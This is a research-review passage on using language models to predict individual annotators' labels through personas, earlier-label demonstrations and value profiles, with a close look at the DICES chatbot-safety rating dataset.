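Reasoning did little to improve predictions of individual labels. Wang and colleagues also trained four smaller models on reasoning examples written by Claude Sonnet 5, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct final labels. Balanced accuracy on individuals was 58.3% without demographics and 56.5% with demographic reasoning. When they replaced a model's stated shifts with shifts from randomly chosen items, the final predictions often improved, which would be unlikely if the original shifts were reliable.

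### Stereotyped personas

A model that reasons about a group may rely on stereotypes. Wang and colleagues instructed models never to infer an opinion from an identity, yet one trained model's output still suggested that women are more sensitive to certain kinds of offence.

Stereotyping also shows up as exaggerated differences between groups. Piot and Parapar (2026), in *From Self to Other*, told three open models to adopt an identity, such as Christian or atheist, and label comments from the Measuring Hate Speech data. Using Cohen's kappa, they then compared agreement between two such personas with agreement between the majority votes of the corresponding human groups.

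| Groups compared | Human annotators | Llama 3.1 8B | Nemo 12B | Qwen 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.649 | 0.258 | 0.678 | 0.135 |
| White and Black | 0.760 | 0.512 | 0.707 | 0.262 |
| Christian and atheist | 0.645 | 0.000 | 0.673 | 0.301 |
| Liberal and conservative | 0.812 | 0.209 | 0.328 | 0.395 |
| Straight and gay | 0.863 | 0.550 | 0.884 | 0.292 |

The human agreement figures are somewhat inflated, because a majority vote smooths out individual differences and the researchers removed "unsure" answers. The political comparison also covers only 96 comments. Even so, two of the three models produced large disagreements that the human groups did not have, and Nemo did so for politics. The kappa of exactly 0 may mean that one of Llama's religious personas gave the same answer to every comment. In a simulated panel, personas like these would produce plenty of disagreement,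 so a developer who judged the panel by its diversity would rate it highly.

The wording of the persona may matter. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) suggests that explicit descriptions such as "a Hispanic woman" are more likely to trigger stereotypes than indirect cues such as "Ms. Hernandez". Piot and Parapar got their closest overall match to human disagreement by asking Llama's personas to predict how the other group would react, for example by asking a female persona how men would see a comment.

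*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports that persona prompts can push predictions systematically in the wrong direction, and that they fail for the groups they describe. It instead proposes correcting the model's labels with some human labels from each group, and spending more of the budget for human labels on groups that the model predicts badly.

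### Optimising the persona prompt

If the wording of a persona prompt matters, software can search for better wording. *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi, 2026) does this for eight personas, each a combination of gender and race, on a collection of social media posts called Social Bias Frames. It uses a method called TextGrad, which starts with a simple persona prompt and tests it on labelled posts. A second language model, GPT-4o, then criticises the prompt based on the mistakes made with it and proposes a revision. The search used 100 examples for training and another 100 for validation.

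They compared the results across eight models, which makes 64 pairs of model and persona.

| Comparison | Significantly better | Significantly worse | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt against default prompt | 34 | 7 | 23 |
| Optimised persona against default prompt | 43 | 5 | 16 |
| Optimised persona against persona prompt | 23 | 12 | 29 |
| Learned combination against optimised persona | 44 | 1 | 19 |

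Optimisation helped more often than it hurt, but no prompt was best in every case. A prompt containing a value profile did about as well as the optimised persona. Every persona-based prompt did poorly at predicting the labels of Hispanic women, who labelled 65% of the posts they were shown as offensive, the highest share of any persona. Given a persona, the models tended to call fewer posts offensive, which moved their predictions away from this group's labels.

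The learned combination is a small classifier that takes the yes-or-no answers from the default, persona, optimised and value-profile prompts. These answers can form only 16 patterns, so the classifier amounts to a table with a label for each pattern. It learns the table from a fifth of the persona's labels, so it can correct a model that labels too few posts offensive for a given group.

These results don't show that the persona itself caused the gains. Atil and colleagues optimised the persona prompt on labelled examples, but not the default prompt. Optimising the default prompt in the same way might also have captured how readily a group calls posts offensive, without any mention of race or gender.

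A demographic persona also describes a group, so two Black women who disagree about a post get the same prediction, however good the prompt. For predicting individuals, even a little of a person's own writing seems to be more useful than their demographics. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) compared how well different things Reddit users had revealed about themselves predicted their verdicts. Demographics were the most useful type of disclosure, but they were less useful than five comments by the same person on similar matters.

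## Showing the model an annotator's earlier labels or stated values

The most direct way to show a model how an annotator labels is to put some of their earlier labels, which researchers call demonstrations, in the prompt. A language model can also condense these labels into a value profile, a short text describing the values that seem to lie behind them. Alternatively, the annotator can state their values in a questionnaire.

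### How demonstrations work

A typical prompt describes the task, lists some items with the annotator's label after each, and ends with a new item that has no label. The model then continues the list by predicting the missing label. This is called in-context learning because the model learns from the examples in its context, without any change to its parameters.

An ideal predictor would use the examples to work out what kind of annotator it is dealing with. If $E$ is the set of demonstrations and $t$ stands for a kind of annotator, it would compute

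$$p(y \mid x, E) = \sum_t p(y \mid x, t)\, p(t \mid E), \qquad p(t \mid E) \propto p(t) \prod_{(x_i, y_i) \in E} p(y_i \mid x_i, t)$$

Language models follow Bayes' rule only approximately, if at all, when they use an annotator's earlier labels, but the rule explains a lot about how those labels affect predictions. Suppose half of annotators are strict and call 80% of crude jokes toxic, while the other half are relaxed and call 20% toxic. With no earlier labels, the predicted chance that someone calls a new crude joke toxic is 50%. It rises to 68% after one crude joke that the person labelled toxic, 76% after two, and 79% after three.

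Demonstrations, unlike a learned annotator vector, can work for an annotator who does not appear in the training data. The model can learn from other annotators how different kinds of people label, and the demonstrations in the prompt show how this annotator labels.

### Which examples, how many and in what order

In the same example, a label on a threat that everyone calls toxic would leave the prediction at 50%. The useful demonstrations are labels on items that divide people. Zhang and Coltekin cite a 2021 study by Kanclerz and colleagues in which a model needed only a few labels per person on highly controversial items to clearly beat one that ignored who the annotator was. Someone who can ask a new annotator for only ten labels should therefore probably ask about contested items.

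When the labels already exist, there are two obvious ways to choose among them. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, compared them for their entry to the 2025 Learning With Disagreements contest. Similarity-based sampling picks earlier items that resemble the new one. It adds examples one at a time, each time choosing the item $x$ that maximizes

$$\lambda\, s(q, x) - (1 - \lambda) \max_{x' \in S} s(x, x')$$

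where $q$ is the new item, $S$ is the set of examples chosen so far, and $s$ measures how similar two texts are. The second term penalizes near-duplicates, and the team set $\lambda$ to 0.7. Stratified sampling ignores the new item and picks examples whose labels occur in roughly the same proportions as in all of the annotator's labels. It drops any answer that the annotator used only once.

Similar items should show what the person thinks about a topic, while a stratified sample shows how they use the scale. Ignatev and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, ten examples per annotator and got these errors on individual labels:

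| Dataset | Contest baseline | Similar examples | Stratified examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm (1 to 6) | 0.238 | 0.175 | 0.172 |
| Irony (yes or no) | 0.316 | 0.294 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrase (−5 to 5) | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Natural language inference | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The prompts for the last two datasets included the annotators' written explanations. Both methods beat the baseline, but the differences between them are too small to show which is better. Stratified examples helped more when the team combined the individual predictions into soft labels, probably because they keep the predicted ratings in the right part of the scale. Ignatev and colleagues point out that stratified sampling is almost the same as random sampling for a yes-or-no question.

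The team submitted the stratified version and came second overall on both contest tasks. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of examples. With Claude Haiku 3.5 or a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, error on the irony data was between 0.375 and 0.399, worse than the baseline. Ignatev and colleagues blame this on the models' weak support for some of the nine languages.

GPT-4o and the other models picked up individual annotators' habits. One annotator in the paraphrase task rated most unrelated questions 0, where the others used negative numbers. The models tended to copy this, and they never predicted 0 for two other annotators who rarely used it. They did worse on items that look straightforward. In one exchange, somebody reminisces about old Indian coins and gets the reply "How old are you?" Most annotators found the reply ironic, but the models often predicted that everyone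 would agree on items like this. Ten of a person's irony ratings may not be much help in predicting which other replies they will find ironic.

More examples improve accuracy, with diminishing returns. Sorensen and colleagues, whose work on value profiles is discussed below, varied the number of examples for raters the model had not seen in training. On the Kumar toxicity data, accuracy was 70.5% with no examples, 71.6% with one, 74.1% with four, 75.5% with eight and 76.3% with up to 32. On a US opinion survey, it rose from 52.0% with none to 60.0% with eight and 62.3% with up to 32.

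The order of the examples can also affect predictions, although it carries no information about the annotator. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) cites work from 2022 in which reordering the same examples substantially changed a model's predictions. Testing every possible prompt is impractical, since ten examples can be chosen from 50 and ordered in about 37 quadrillion ways. In *Easier to Judge than to Find*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead draw sets of examples at random and train a second model to judge whether a given set will work for a given question. A simpler precaution is to average predictions over a few random orders. Training on shuffled examples should also make a model less sensitive to order.

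### Opt-ICL trains the model to use examples

*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the contest's overall winner on both tasks, a system that trains a model to learn from demonstrations. Sorensen and Choi started with the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open Google model, and trained it in two steps.

The first step used more than 40 datasets in which answers vary or are uncertain. Each training text contained a task description and a shuffled list of items with answers, and the model learned to predict only the answers. The second step repeated this on the contest data, with all the labels in one text coming from the same annotator. The model was thus trained to predict a person's second label from the first, their third from the first two, and so on. Sorensen and Choi call this meta-learning, or learning to learn, because each annotator is a small separate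 task.

The system fills a prompt of up to 3,000 tokens (word fragments) with randomly chosen examples of the annotator's labels. About 16 examples fit for irony, 35 for paraphrases and 29 for each of the other two datasets. The system then computes the probability of every possible answer. For yes-or-no questions it submits the most probable answer, and for ratings it submits the median of the distribution, which minimizes the expected absolute error if the probabilities are right.

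Opt-ICL came first at predicting individual labels on sarcasm and irony, and tied for second on paraphrases and inference. Nguyen and Dang's model beat it on those last two with the help of explanations for the labels being predicted, whereas Opt-ICL's prompts contained explanations only for earlier labels. Sorensen and Choi also removed parts of the system one at a time:

| Version | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
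|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| No demographics | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.122 | 0.268 |
| One example instead of many | 0.185 | 0.305 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
| No training on the 40 datasets | 0.157 | 0.303 | 0.120 | 0.247 |
| No training on the contest data | 0.191 | 0.316 | 0.123 | 0.257 |
| No training at all | 0.192 | 0.336 | 0.129 | 0.243 |
| No training, 27-billion-parameter model | 0.176 | 0.312 | 0.120 | 0.246 |

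Cutting the prompt to one example made predictions significantly worse on all four datasets. Removing demographics made a significant difference only on the irony dataset, where the difference was small. On the paraphrase dataset, the prompt also included an annotator ID, so the model could have learned about each of the four annotators during training. But its error nearly doubled with only one example, so it apparently learned little about them.

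Sorensen and Choi describe the examples as crucial. They clearly were on paraphrases, but training helped more on irony, where the trained model with one example had an error of 0.305 and the untrained model with about 16 examples had an error of 0.336, worse than the baseline. Deciding whether a reply is ironic in nine languages is hard in itself, and an annotator's earlier labels don't teach a model how to do it. Training seems to have made the results in the inference column slightly worse, but that test set has only 50 items and none of the differences is significant.

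The main drawback is slow prediction. Predicting the 18,693 irony labels in the test set took 23.5 hours on one high-end graphics processor, or 4.5 seconds per label, because the model reprocessed the examples every time. Sorensen and Choi had not optimized this, and storing the processed examples would avoid much of the work. The contest also had no new annotators, so it did not test whether the method works for them. Sorensen and Choi expect the method to adapt to new annotators, and the best evidence that examples work for them comes from the research on value profiles.

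### From five labels to a value profile

Suppose a rater, F, has labelled five comments.

| Comment | F's label | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| A rant about a late train, full of swearing | not toxic | toxic |
| A mild joke that women can't park | toxic | not toxic |
| A threat to hit a neighbour | toxic | toxic |
| A question about bus times | not toxic | not toxic |
| A polite remark that people from the next town are lazy | toxic | not toxic |

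A language model, the encoder, reads the comments with F's labels, but not the majority labels, and writes a profile: "Tolerates swearing. Objects to generalizations about groups, even polite ones. Objects to threats." A second model, the decoder, reads this profile and a new comment and gives a probability for each label.

The new comment is a gentle joke that pensioners can't use computers. Without information about the rater, the decoder gives a "toxic" label a probability of 30%. With F's profile, the probability rises to 75%, so the predicted label changes. For a restaurant review full of swearing, the profile might lower the probability from 65% to 25%. A single strictness threshold for F could not raise one probability and lower the other.

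Sorensen and colleagues built this system with a frozen encoder and a trained decoder. The encoder was an ordinary language model prompted to list the rater's likely values and beliefs, and the decoder was the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Because the encoder wasn't trained on the decoder's errors, the profiles stayed in ordinary language and couldn't turn into a code that only the decoder could interpret. The researchers randomly assigned half the raters to training and half to testing, and repeated this five times. They also split each rater's labels into one set for writing the profile and another for the decoder to predict.

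| Dataset | What raters judged | Raters | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | US survey questions, many of them political | about 10,000 | 731,000 |
| Kumar toxicity data | Online comments, toxic or not | 864 | 37,000 |
| DICES | Safety of chatbot conversations | 160 | 65,000 |
| ValuePrism | Morality of actions | about 4,500 | 199,000 |
| Habermas | UK political statements | 259 | 3,100 |
| PRISM | Which chatbot reply is better | about 1,400 | 8,000 |

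Each "rater" in ValuePrism is a value, right or duty, such as personal liberty, rather than a person, and its labels record how that value bears on different actions. A rater that consists of one value should be unusually easy to summarize in a profile.

### Labels beat profiles, and profiles usually beat demographics

Sorensen and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each kind of information about the rater and compared how much usable information each kind provided, measured as the drop in log loss.

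| Information about the rater | Toxicity: accuracy | Toxicity: bits per label | US opinions: accuracy | US opinions: bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 0 | 52.0% | 0 |
| All demographics | 70.7% | 0.004 | 61.0% | 0.185 |
| Value profile | 74.8% | 0.087 | 60.3% | 0.169 |
| Profile and demographics | 75.0% | 0.085 | 62.4% | 0.228 |
| One earlier label | 71.6% | 0.023 | 53.9% | 0.033 |
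| Up to 8 earlier labels | 75.5% | 0.100 | 60.0% | 0.169 |
| Up to 32 earlier labels | 76.3% | 0.114 | 62.3% | 0.228 |

On toxicity, a single earlier label improved predictions more than all 18 demographic variables together. On US opinions, demographics improved predictions more than either eight labels or the profile. Most of that improvement came from two questions, about political ideology and party. Knowing that someone calls themselves very conservative helps predict many of their answers to a survey about politics, so this is weak evidence that age or race would help in other tasks.

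On the four large datasets, profiles kept between 71% and 94% of the usable information in the demonstrations, with the highest figure on ValuePrism. The estimates for the two small datasets are too noisy to use. PRISM profiles, for example, appeared to contain more than twice as much information as the labels they came from.

The 70% figure has two caveats. First, it depends on a strong encoder. The profiles in the table came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's leading model at the time, and kept 76% of the information on toxicity. Profiles from Gemma 2 kept 18% with the nine-billion-parameter version and 33% with the 27-billion-parameter version. Second, the encoder used all the labels set aside for the profile, while the comparison prompt had room for at most 32, or 16 on DICES. Many raters had more than that, so some profiles drew on labels that the demonstrations left out. This overstates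 how well the profiles compress labels, although being able to use a long labelling history is also a real advantage.

*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by another group, reported less favourable results. It used two small models to predict the labels of the four annotators in the VariErr inference data. The prompt included 50 earlier labels with explanations, a profile based on those 50, or both.

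| Information about the annotator | Accuracy, Qwen3 4B | Accuracy, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| ID only | 47.2% | 31.5% |
| Profile | 49.2% | 33.8% |
| 50 labels | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| Profile and 50 labels | 54.5% | 41.2% |
| Separate fine-tuning for each annotator | 63.8% | 51.2% |

Profiles alone added only about two points here, and on paraphrase ratings they increased Llama's average error from 3.2 to 4.2 points. This is most likely because nobody had trained these models to use a profile, whereas Sorensen and colleagues trained their decoder on thousands of labels. The task may also matter, because judging whether one sentence follows from another depends on reading habits, such as how much a person is willing to assume, that a short summary may miss.

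Fine-tuning did best, but it used hundreds of labels per annotator, while the prompts included 50. Chen and colleagues also found that prompting worked much better with models of 70 and 235 billion parameters, which narrowed the gap with fine-tuning. Prompting can probably do better today than the figures for small models suggest.

### Grouping raters by profile

A separate profile for everyone may be more detail than a dataset builder wants. Sorensen and colleagues also developed a way to sort raters into a few groups, each with one shared profile. The groups come from the following steps:

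1. Pick 100 value profiles at random as candidates.
2. Run the decoder on every combination of item and candidate profile, and store the probabilities.
3. For each rater $a$ and profile $v$, add up the log loss on the rater's known labels, $L(a, v) = -\sum_x \log p(y_a(x) \mid x, v)$.
4. Find the set $C$ of, say, four profiles with the lowest total loss when every rater gets the best profile in the set:

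$$\min_{C} \sum_a \min_{v \in C} L(a, v)$$

5. Assign each new rater to the profile in $C$ that best predicts the few labels they have given.

There are about 186 billion ways to choose eight profiles from 100, so step 4 uses a shortcut. It starts with any set of eight, replaces one profile at a time with whichever candidate lowers the total loss most, and stops when no replacement helps. Step 2 takes the most computation. With 100 profiles and 19,000 comments in the toxicity data, it requires 1.9 million predictions.

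This method works on sparse crowdsourced data, unlike the agreement-based clustering in *Beyond Majority Voting*, because it compares each rater with a profile rather than with other raters.

How well grouping people works depends on how they disagree. On US opinions, two groups kept 56% of the usable information and eight kept 77%, about as much as individual profiles. On toxicity, two groups were no better than none, and eight kept 46%, compared with 76% for individual profiles. Opinions on US politics seem to fall into a few camps, whereas people object to comments for more varied reasons. With four groups, the profiles predicted labels better than the best single demographic variable on both datasets (ideology for opinions and the importance of religion for toxicity).

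### Calibration

A decoder is calibrated if the labels it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues found that their trained decoders were nearly calibrated. Calibration matters when adding up predictions across raters, because overconfident predictions would make a group look more divided or more united than it is.

Training on the dataset seems important for calibration. Without it, the chat version of Gemma 2 was more accurate than the base version on five of the six datasets, but the base version had lower log loss on four because its probabilities were better calibrated. If a developer prompts a chatbot with a profile without training it on the dataset, its stated confidence may be unreliable.

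Good calibration doesn't show that a model captures differences between individual annotators. A text-only model that always returned the exact soft label would be perfectly calibrated, yet it would make the same prediction for every annotator. A decoder can also be calibrated on average while being too confident about one group and not confident enough about another. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) addresses this by grouping labels with similar values and calibrating the model within each group, though its results depend on how good the groups are.

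### When the profile is wrong

F's labels may have another explanation: F could be a woman from the next town who objected to two comments because they were about her. The joke about pensioners might then not bother her. The labels fit both explanations, but the profile includes only one, and a decoder given only the profile can't recover the other. The profile reduces the log loss on the joke from 1.74 bits to 0.42 if F labels it toxic, but raises it from 0.51 bits to 2 if F doesn't. One more label, on a generalization about a group F doesn't belong to, would help distinguish the two explanations.

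The encoder's instructions make such mistakes more likely. They call for general beliefs and include the line "It is okay to be speculative as long as you are exhaustive." This may help prediction, since the decoder can learn to ignore weak guesses, but it is a poor way to describe a person. *Value Faces* (2026), which infers people's values from their online conversations, lets the model answer "no data" for any value a conversation doesn't touch on. Without that option, the model gave low scores to values that hadn't come up, as if the person opposed them.

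Some profiles also contain criticism of the rater. One that the clustering method selected lists "Lack of awareness of subtle forms of toxicity" as a value, but the rater may have noticed the subtle remarks and decided they were harmless.

Sorensen and colleagues tested whether the decoder's predictions reflect what a profile says. They asked Gemini to match two profiles to two sets of predictions, and it did so correctly in 80% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset. They used the pairs of profiles that produced the most different predictions, which made the test easier. The test also doesn't show whether a profile is true of the rater. Checking that would require asking the raters, which Sorensen and colleagues leave to future work.

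An accurate profile can also be a problem, because it may reveal things the person never chose to disclose. When the clustering method divided the survey respondents into two groups, one consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives, although the encoder was given no demographic data. People who agree to rate comments have not necessarily agreed to let a company record their politics. Chen and colleagues say that models of individual annotators need appropriate consent and should not be used to infer private attributes. Demonstrations contain much of the same information, but a written profile is easier to read, search and share.

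Asking people about their values directly avoids having to guess them. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) collected stated values from 959 people in the US with a 57-item questionnaire, in which respondents rate from 1 to 6 how similar they are to the person each item describes. The researchers average the answers into a score for each of 19 values, such as tradition or security, and adjust the scores for how highly the respondent rates values in general. This works for someone who has never labelled anything. But a high score for tradition is weak evidence of whether a person minds swearing, so a few questions about the labelling task would probably predict more. Sorensen and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a model drafts the profile and the person corrects it.

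### Choosing between labels, profiles and attributes

The number of labels available from each person usually decides the matter.

| What you have for each annotator | What to try first |
|---|---|
| No labels, and a topic closely tied to group identity, such as party politics | Attributes, especially ideology and party |
| No labels, and any other topic | A text-only model, or a few direct questions about the task |
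| 1 to about 30 labels | All of the labels as demonstrations |
| More labels than fit in a prompt | Demonstrations plus a profile based on the full history |
| Hundreds of labels from a fixed pool | A user token or separate fine-tuning, compared with demonstrations |

If you can collect new labels, about eight per person is a good target. On the large datasets, eight labels gave roughly three quarters or more of the benefit of the longest prompts. If you have labels from a few hundred other annotators, training the model to use demonstrations, as Opt-ICL does, is also worthwhile.

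Profiles take less compute than demonstrations. The irony prompts in Opt-ICL averaged about 2,500 tokens, for a total of 48 million across the test set. If a profile took 150 tokens and the new item another 160, the total would be about 6 million. The saving is smaller if the system can store the processed demonstrations, which is only possible when it uses the same examples for every item. Similarity-based sampling chooses different examples for each item, and its benefits so far are too small to justify the extra compute.

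Profiles are the better choice when somebody has to inspect or correct the information the model uses about a person, for example in a personalised filter with a settings page. The user can delete "tolerates swearing" from a profile, but changing a prediction based on 30 old labels means working out which of them caused it. Profiles should be tested against demonstrations on held-out annotators before they are relied on, using the same encoder that will be deployed. If privacy is the main concern, a handful of shared group profiles reveals less about each person, but would considerably reduce accuracy on toxicity.

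## Predicting each rater's safety judgments on DICES

DICES (Diversity In Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) is a dataset of chatbot conversations. At least 60 people rated each conversation, while most datasets have three to five raters per item. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues created it to study how different people judge the safety of a chatbot's replies (*DICES Dataset*, 2023).

The conversations come from a pool of about 8,000 in which people tried to provoke an early Google chatbot into giving an unsafe answer. Each conversation has at most five turns, and raters judge only the chatbot's last reply. In the smaller of the two sets, about 22% of the conversations concern race, 14% politics and 10% gender. Experts rated more than 40% of these conversations as benign.

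Raters first say whether they can understand the conversation. They then answer yes, no or unsure to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations, such as promoting a brand. Aroyo and colleagues combine these answers into one overall label, which is "unsafe" if any answer is yes, "unsure" if there is no yes but at least one unsure, and "safe" if every answer is no. In the smaller set, just over 60% of the overall labels are safe, 33% are unsafe and 6% are unsure.

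This rule can magnify small differences between raters. If a rater answers yes to each of 16 questions 2.5% of the time, independently, they will call 33% of conversations unsafe. At 5% per question, they will call 56% unsafe. The real effect is probably weaker, because a bad reply tends to get a yes on several questions at once. The rule also hides raters' reasons, since two raters get the same label even if one objects to a reply's politics and the other to its bias.

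| | DICES-350 | DICES-990 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 350 | 990 |
| Raters | 123, all in the US | 173, with 93 in India and 80 in the US |
| Ratings per conversation | 123 | 60 to 70 |
| Conversations per rater | All 350 | About 417 on average |
| Safety questions | 16 | 24 |
| Raters flagged as low quality | 19 | 13 |
| Expert safety labels | All conversations | None |

The experts who labelled DICES-350 write rating guidelines and oversee safety evaluations. One expert labelled each conversation, and a pool of five checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. The expert chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe on 30%, and the reverse was true on 4%. A model that perfectly reproduced the crowd's majority label would pass many replies that the experts would flag.

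Aroyo and colleagues flagged raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Speed has little to do with a person's opinions, but the second criterion could in principle flag a sincere and very lenient rater. The released data still includes the flagged raters' labels, so each research team has to decide whether to drop them.

### What the dense ratings allow

Every DICES-350 rater labeled the same 350 conversations, so it is easy to see whether any two raters disagree systematically. Sarumi and colleagues mostly saw gains level off at a couple of hundred labels per rater, fewer than each rater supplied here.

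The soft labels are also much more reliable. If a third of people would call a reply unsafe, the share among five raters will typically be off by about 21 percentage points, compared with about five points for the 104 raters who remain after filtering. A dissenting rater in DICES is therefore disagreeing with a well-measured majority, whereas in a five-person dataset replacing one rater could have reversed the vote.

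The main weakness is the small number of conversations. A 20% test set from DICES-350 contains 8,610 labels but only 70 conversations, so a model's error in interpreting one reply can affect its predictions for 123 labels. Small differences between models on this data may come from a handful of conversations.

The chatbot is also old. Its replies are often friendly and non-committal, and it tends to express confusion or ask a question where a current chatbot would probably refuse or explain. People's reactions to such replies may poorly predict how they would judge a long medical answer or an agent that acts on a user's behalf.

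### Prediction results

Four studies have used DICES to compare ways of giving a model information about the rater. Orlikowski and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with raters' attributes or IDs, Sorensen and colleagues tested value profiles, Wang and colleagues prompted models with raters' demographics, and Xu and colleagues built a mixture of experts.

| Study | Subset | What the test held out | Model | Metric | Result |
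|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlikowski and colleagues | DICES-350 | Conversations | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | Macro F1 | Attributes beat text only; IDs beat it by much more |
| Orlikowski and colleagues | DICES-350 | Raters | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | Macro F1 | Negligible gain from attributes or IDs |
| Sorensen and colleagues | DICES-990 | Raters | Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | Log loss | Significant gain from earlier labels and from profiles written by Gemini; minimal gain from demographics |
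| Wang and colleagues | Probably both, pooled | Nothing, since the models had no training on the task | Nine prompted models | Balanced accuracy | Gain of 0.2 points from attributes, averaged over DICES and two other datasets |
| Xu and colleagues | DICES-350 | Conversations | Mixture of experts | Mean absolute error | Worse than a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which had the lowest error |

The results in the table are not comparable enough to rank these methods. The first two rows share a model and a metric, but their test sets differ, so only the gains within each row are meaningful. The value-profile result uses other conversations and raters, and no formula converts a drop in log loss into a gain in F1. Wang and colleagues reduced the labels to offensive or not, while Orlikowski and colleagues predicted all three answers. Their test set has 134 conversations, a tenth of the two subsets combined,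 so they probably pooled the subsets. The fourth row averages results from DICES and two datasets of offensive comments, so it gives no separate figure for DICES.

The first and last rows come closest to a fair comparison, since both use the same conversations and hold out some of them. In both, a fine-tuned Llama model did well. Xu and colleagues suggest that demographics influence DICES ratings too little to give their mixture of experts much useful information. When Wang and colleagues reran the mixture of experts on their three datasets, its balanced accuracy on individual labels was 50.5%, about the same as chance. A BERT model without rater information reached 54.3%. The mixture of experts was designed to predict ratings on a scale, so switching to yes-or-no labels may have lowered its accuracy.

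The gain from IDs in the first row is probably somewhat inflated. Orlikowski and colleagues describe a pool of 104 raters, but their training and test sets contain all 123, including the 19 who were flagged. If a rater gave every conversation the same label, a model can easily predict that label from the rater's ID. If all 19 flagged raters had done this, the model could get 15% of the test labels right from the ID alone. Xu and colleagues also kept all 123 raters. Anyone who repeats these experiments should report results with and without the flagged raters.

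IDs also improved predictions of how raters would split. Orlikowski and colleagues found that for most tasks, including safety, their ID-based model predicted the distribution of labels almost as well on contested items as on items where people mostly agreed. The text-only model did noticeably worse on the contested ones.

On DICES, value profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro improved predictions significantly, but those written by the two smaller Gemma 2 models did not. The smaller models' profiles did help on the other three large datasets. Safety conversations may be harder to summarise than comments because the rater is judging a reply in context.

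### Raters differ mainly in strictness

Sorensen and colleagues sorted DICES raters into groups, each sharing one value profile, and these groups give the clearest picture of how the raters differ. Two groups kept 60% of the usable information in the raters' earlier labels, and eight did about as well as a separate profile for each rater. With two groups, one profile includes "High tolerance for offensive language" and "Narrow definition of toxicity", while the other includes "Sensitivity to potential harm". The two groups seem to differ mostly in how readily they call something unsafe. With four groups, the profiles include more specific views, such as that context and intent matter.

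A simple model of strictness gives each conversation $x$ a severity $\theta_x$ and each rater $a$ a strictness $s_a$:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{1 - P(\text{unsafe})} = \theta_x + s_a$$

The left side is the log-odds of the label "unsafe". Suppose a contested reply has a severity of −0.4, so a rater of average strictness calls it unsafe 40% of the time. For a strict rater, the model adds 1.4, which gives log-odds of 1.0 and a probability of 73%. For a lenient rater, it subtracts 1.0, which gives log-odds of −1.4 and a probability of 20%. The model predicts opposite labels for the two raters, although it has no information about what either rater objects to.

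| Reply | Severity | Lenient rater | Average rater | Strict rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless banter | −3.0 | 2% | 5% | 17% |
| Contested reply | −0.4 | 20% | 40% | 73% |
| Blatant abuse | 2.5 | 82% | 92% | 98% |

Strictness changes the predicted label only for the contested reply, so a test set full of clear cases would show little of the benefit of knowing a rater's strictness. A few labels are enough to estimate it. If strict and lenient raters are equally common, one "unsafe" label on a reply like the contested one raises the probability that a new rater is strict from 50% to 79%, and a second raises it to 93%. This helps explain why a short list of a rater's earlier labels is useful on DICES when a demographic profile is not.

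The text-only model with one adjustable threshold per rater is therefore the baseline to beat on DICES.

### Real group differences that barely help

Demographics explain little of the variation in strictness. Splitting raters into the two value-profile groups predicted labels better than splitting them by country, the best single demographic attribute in DICES-990. When Sorensen and colleagues used four groups, each drew almost evenly from all the demographic categories. Wang and colleagues found that no single attribute explains more than 1.7% of the variation among labels for the same DICES conversation.

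In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) found clear demographic effects in the same data. They analysed both subsets with a multilevel model, which gives each rater and conversation its own adjustment and estimates what group membership adds. Race and gender interacted, with especially strong effects among South Asian and East Asian women. Raters of every ethnicity reported more safety problems in more harmful conversations, but the increase was largest among Indigenous and South Asian raters.

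The two findings are compatible. Suppose 27% of one group and 39% of another call a reply unsafe, and the groups are the same size. With enough raters and conversations, a gap of 12 percentage points is easy to detect, and it could matter a great deal to the second group. But group membership explains only about 1.6% of the variation in labels. The best guess for a member of either group is still "safe", so knowing the group doesn't improve accuracy, though it does reduce log loss by about 0.01 bits per label.

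Homan and colleagues asked whether groups differ on average, and their method suits that question. Their results are not evidence that demographic prompting can predict individual raters, nor is the 1.7% figure evidence that a safety team can recruit all its raters from one group.

Strictness also leaves out how strongly a rater responds to severity. Someone may call mild and extreme replies unsafe at nearly the same rate, which no single threshold can reproduce. The model can allow for this by multiplying severity by a number $g_a$ for each rater:

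$$\log\frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{1 - P(\text{unsafe})} = g_a\,\theta_x + s_a$$

With $g_a$ at 0.5 and average strictness, a rater would call the harmless banter unsafe 18% of the time and the blatant abuse unsafe 78% of the time. The strict rater would call the banter unsafe about as often, but would be much more likely to object to the contested reply (73% against 45%) and the blatant abuse (98% against 78%).

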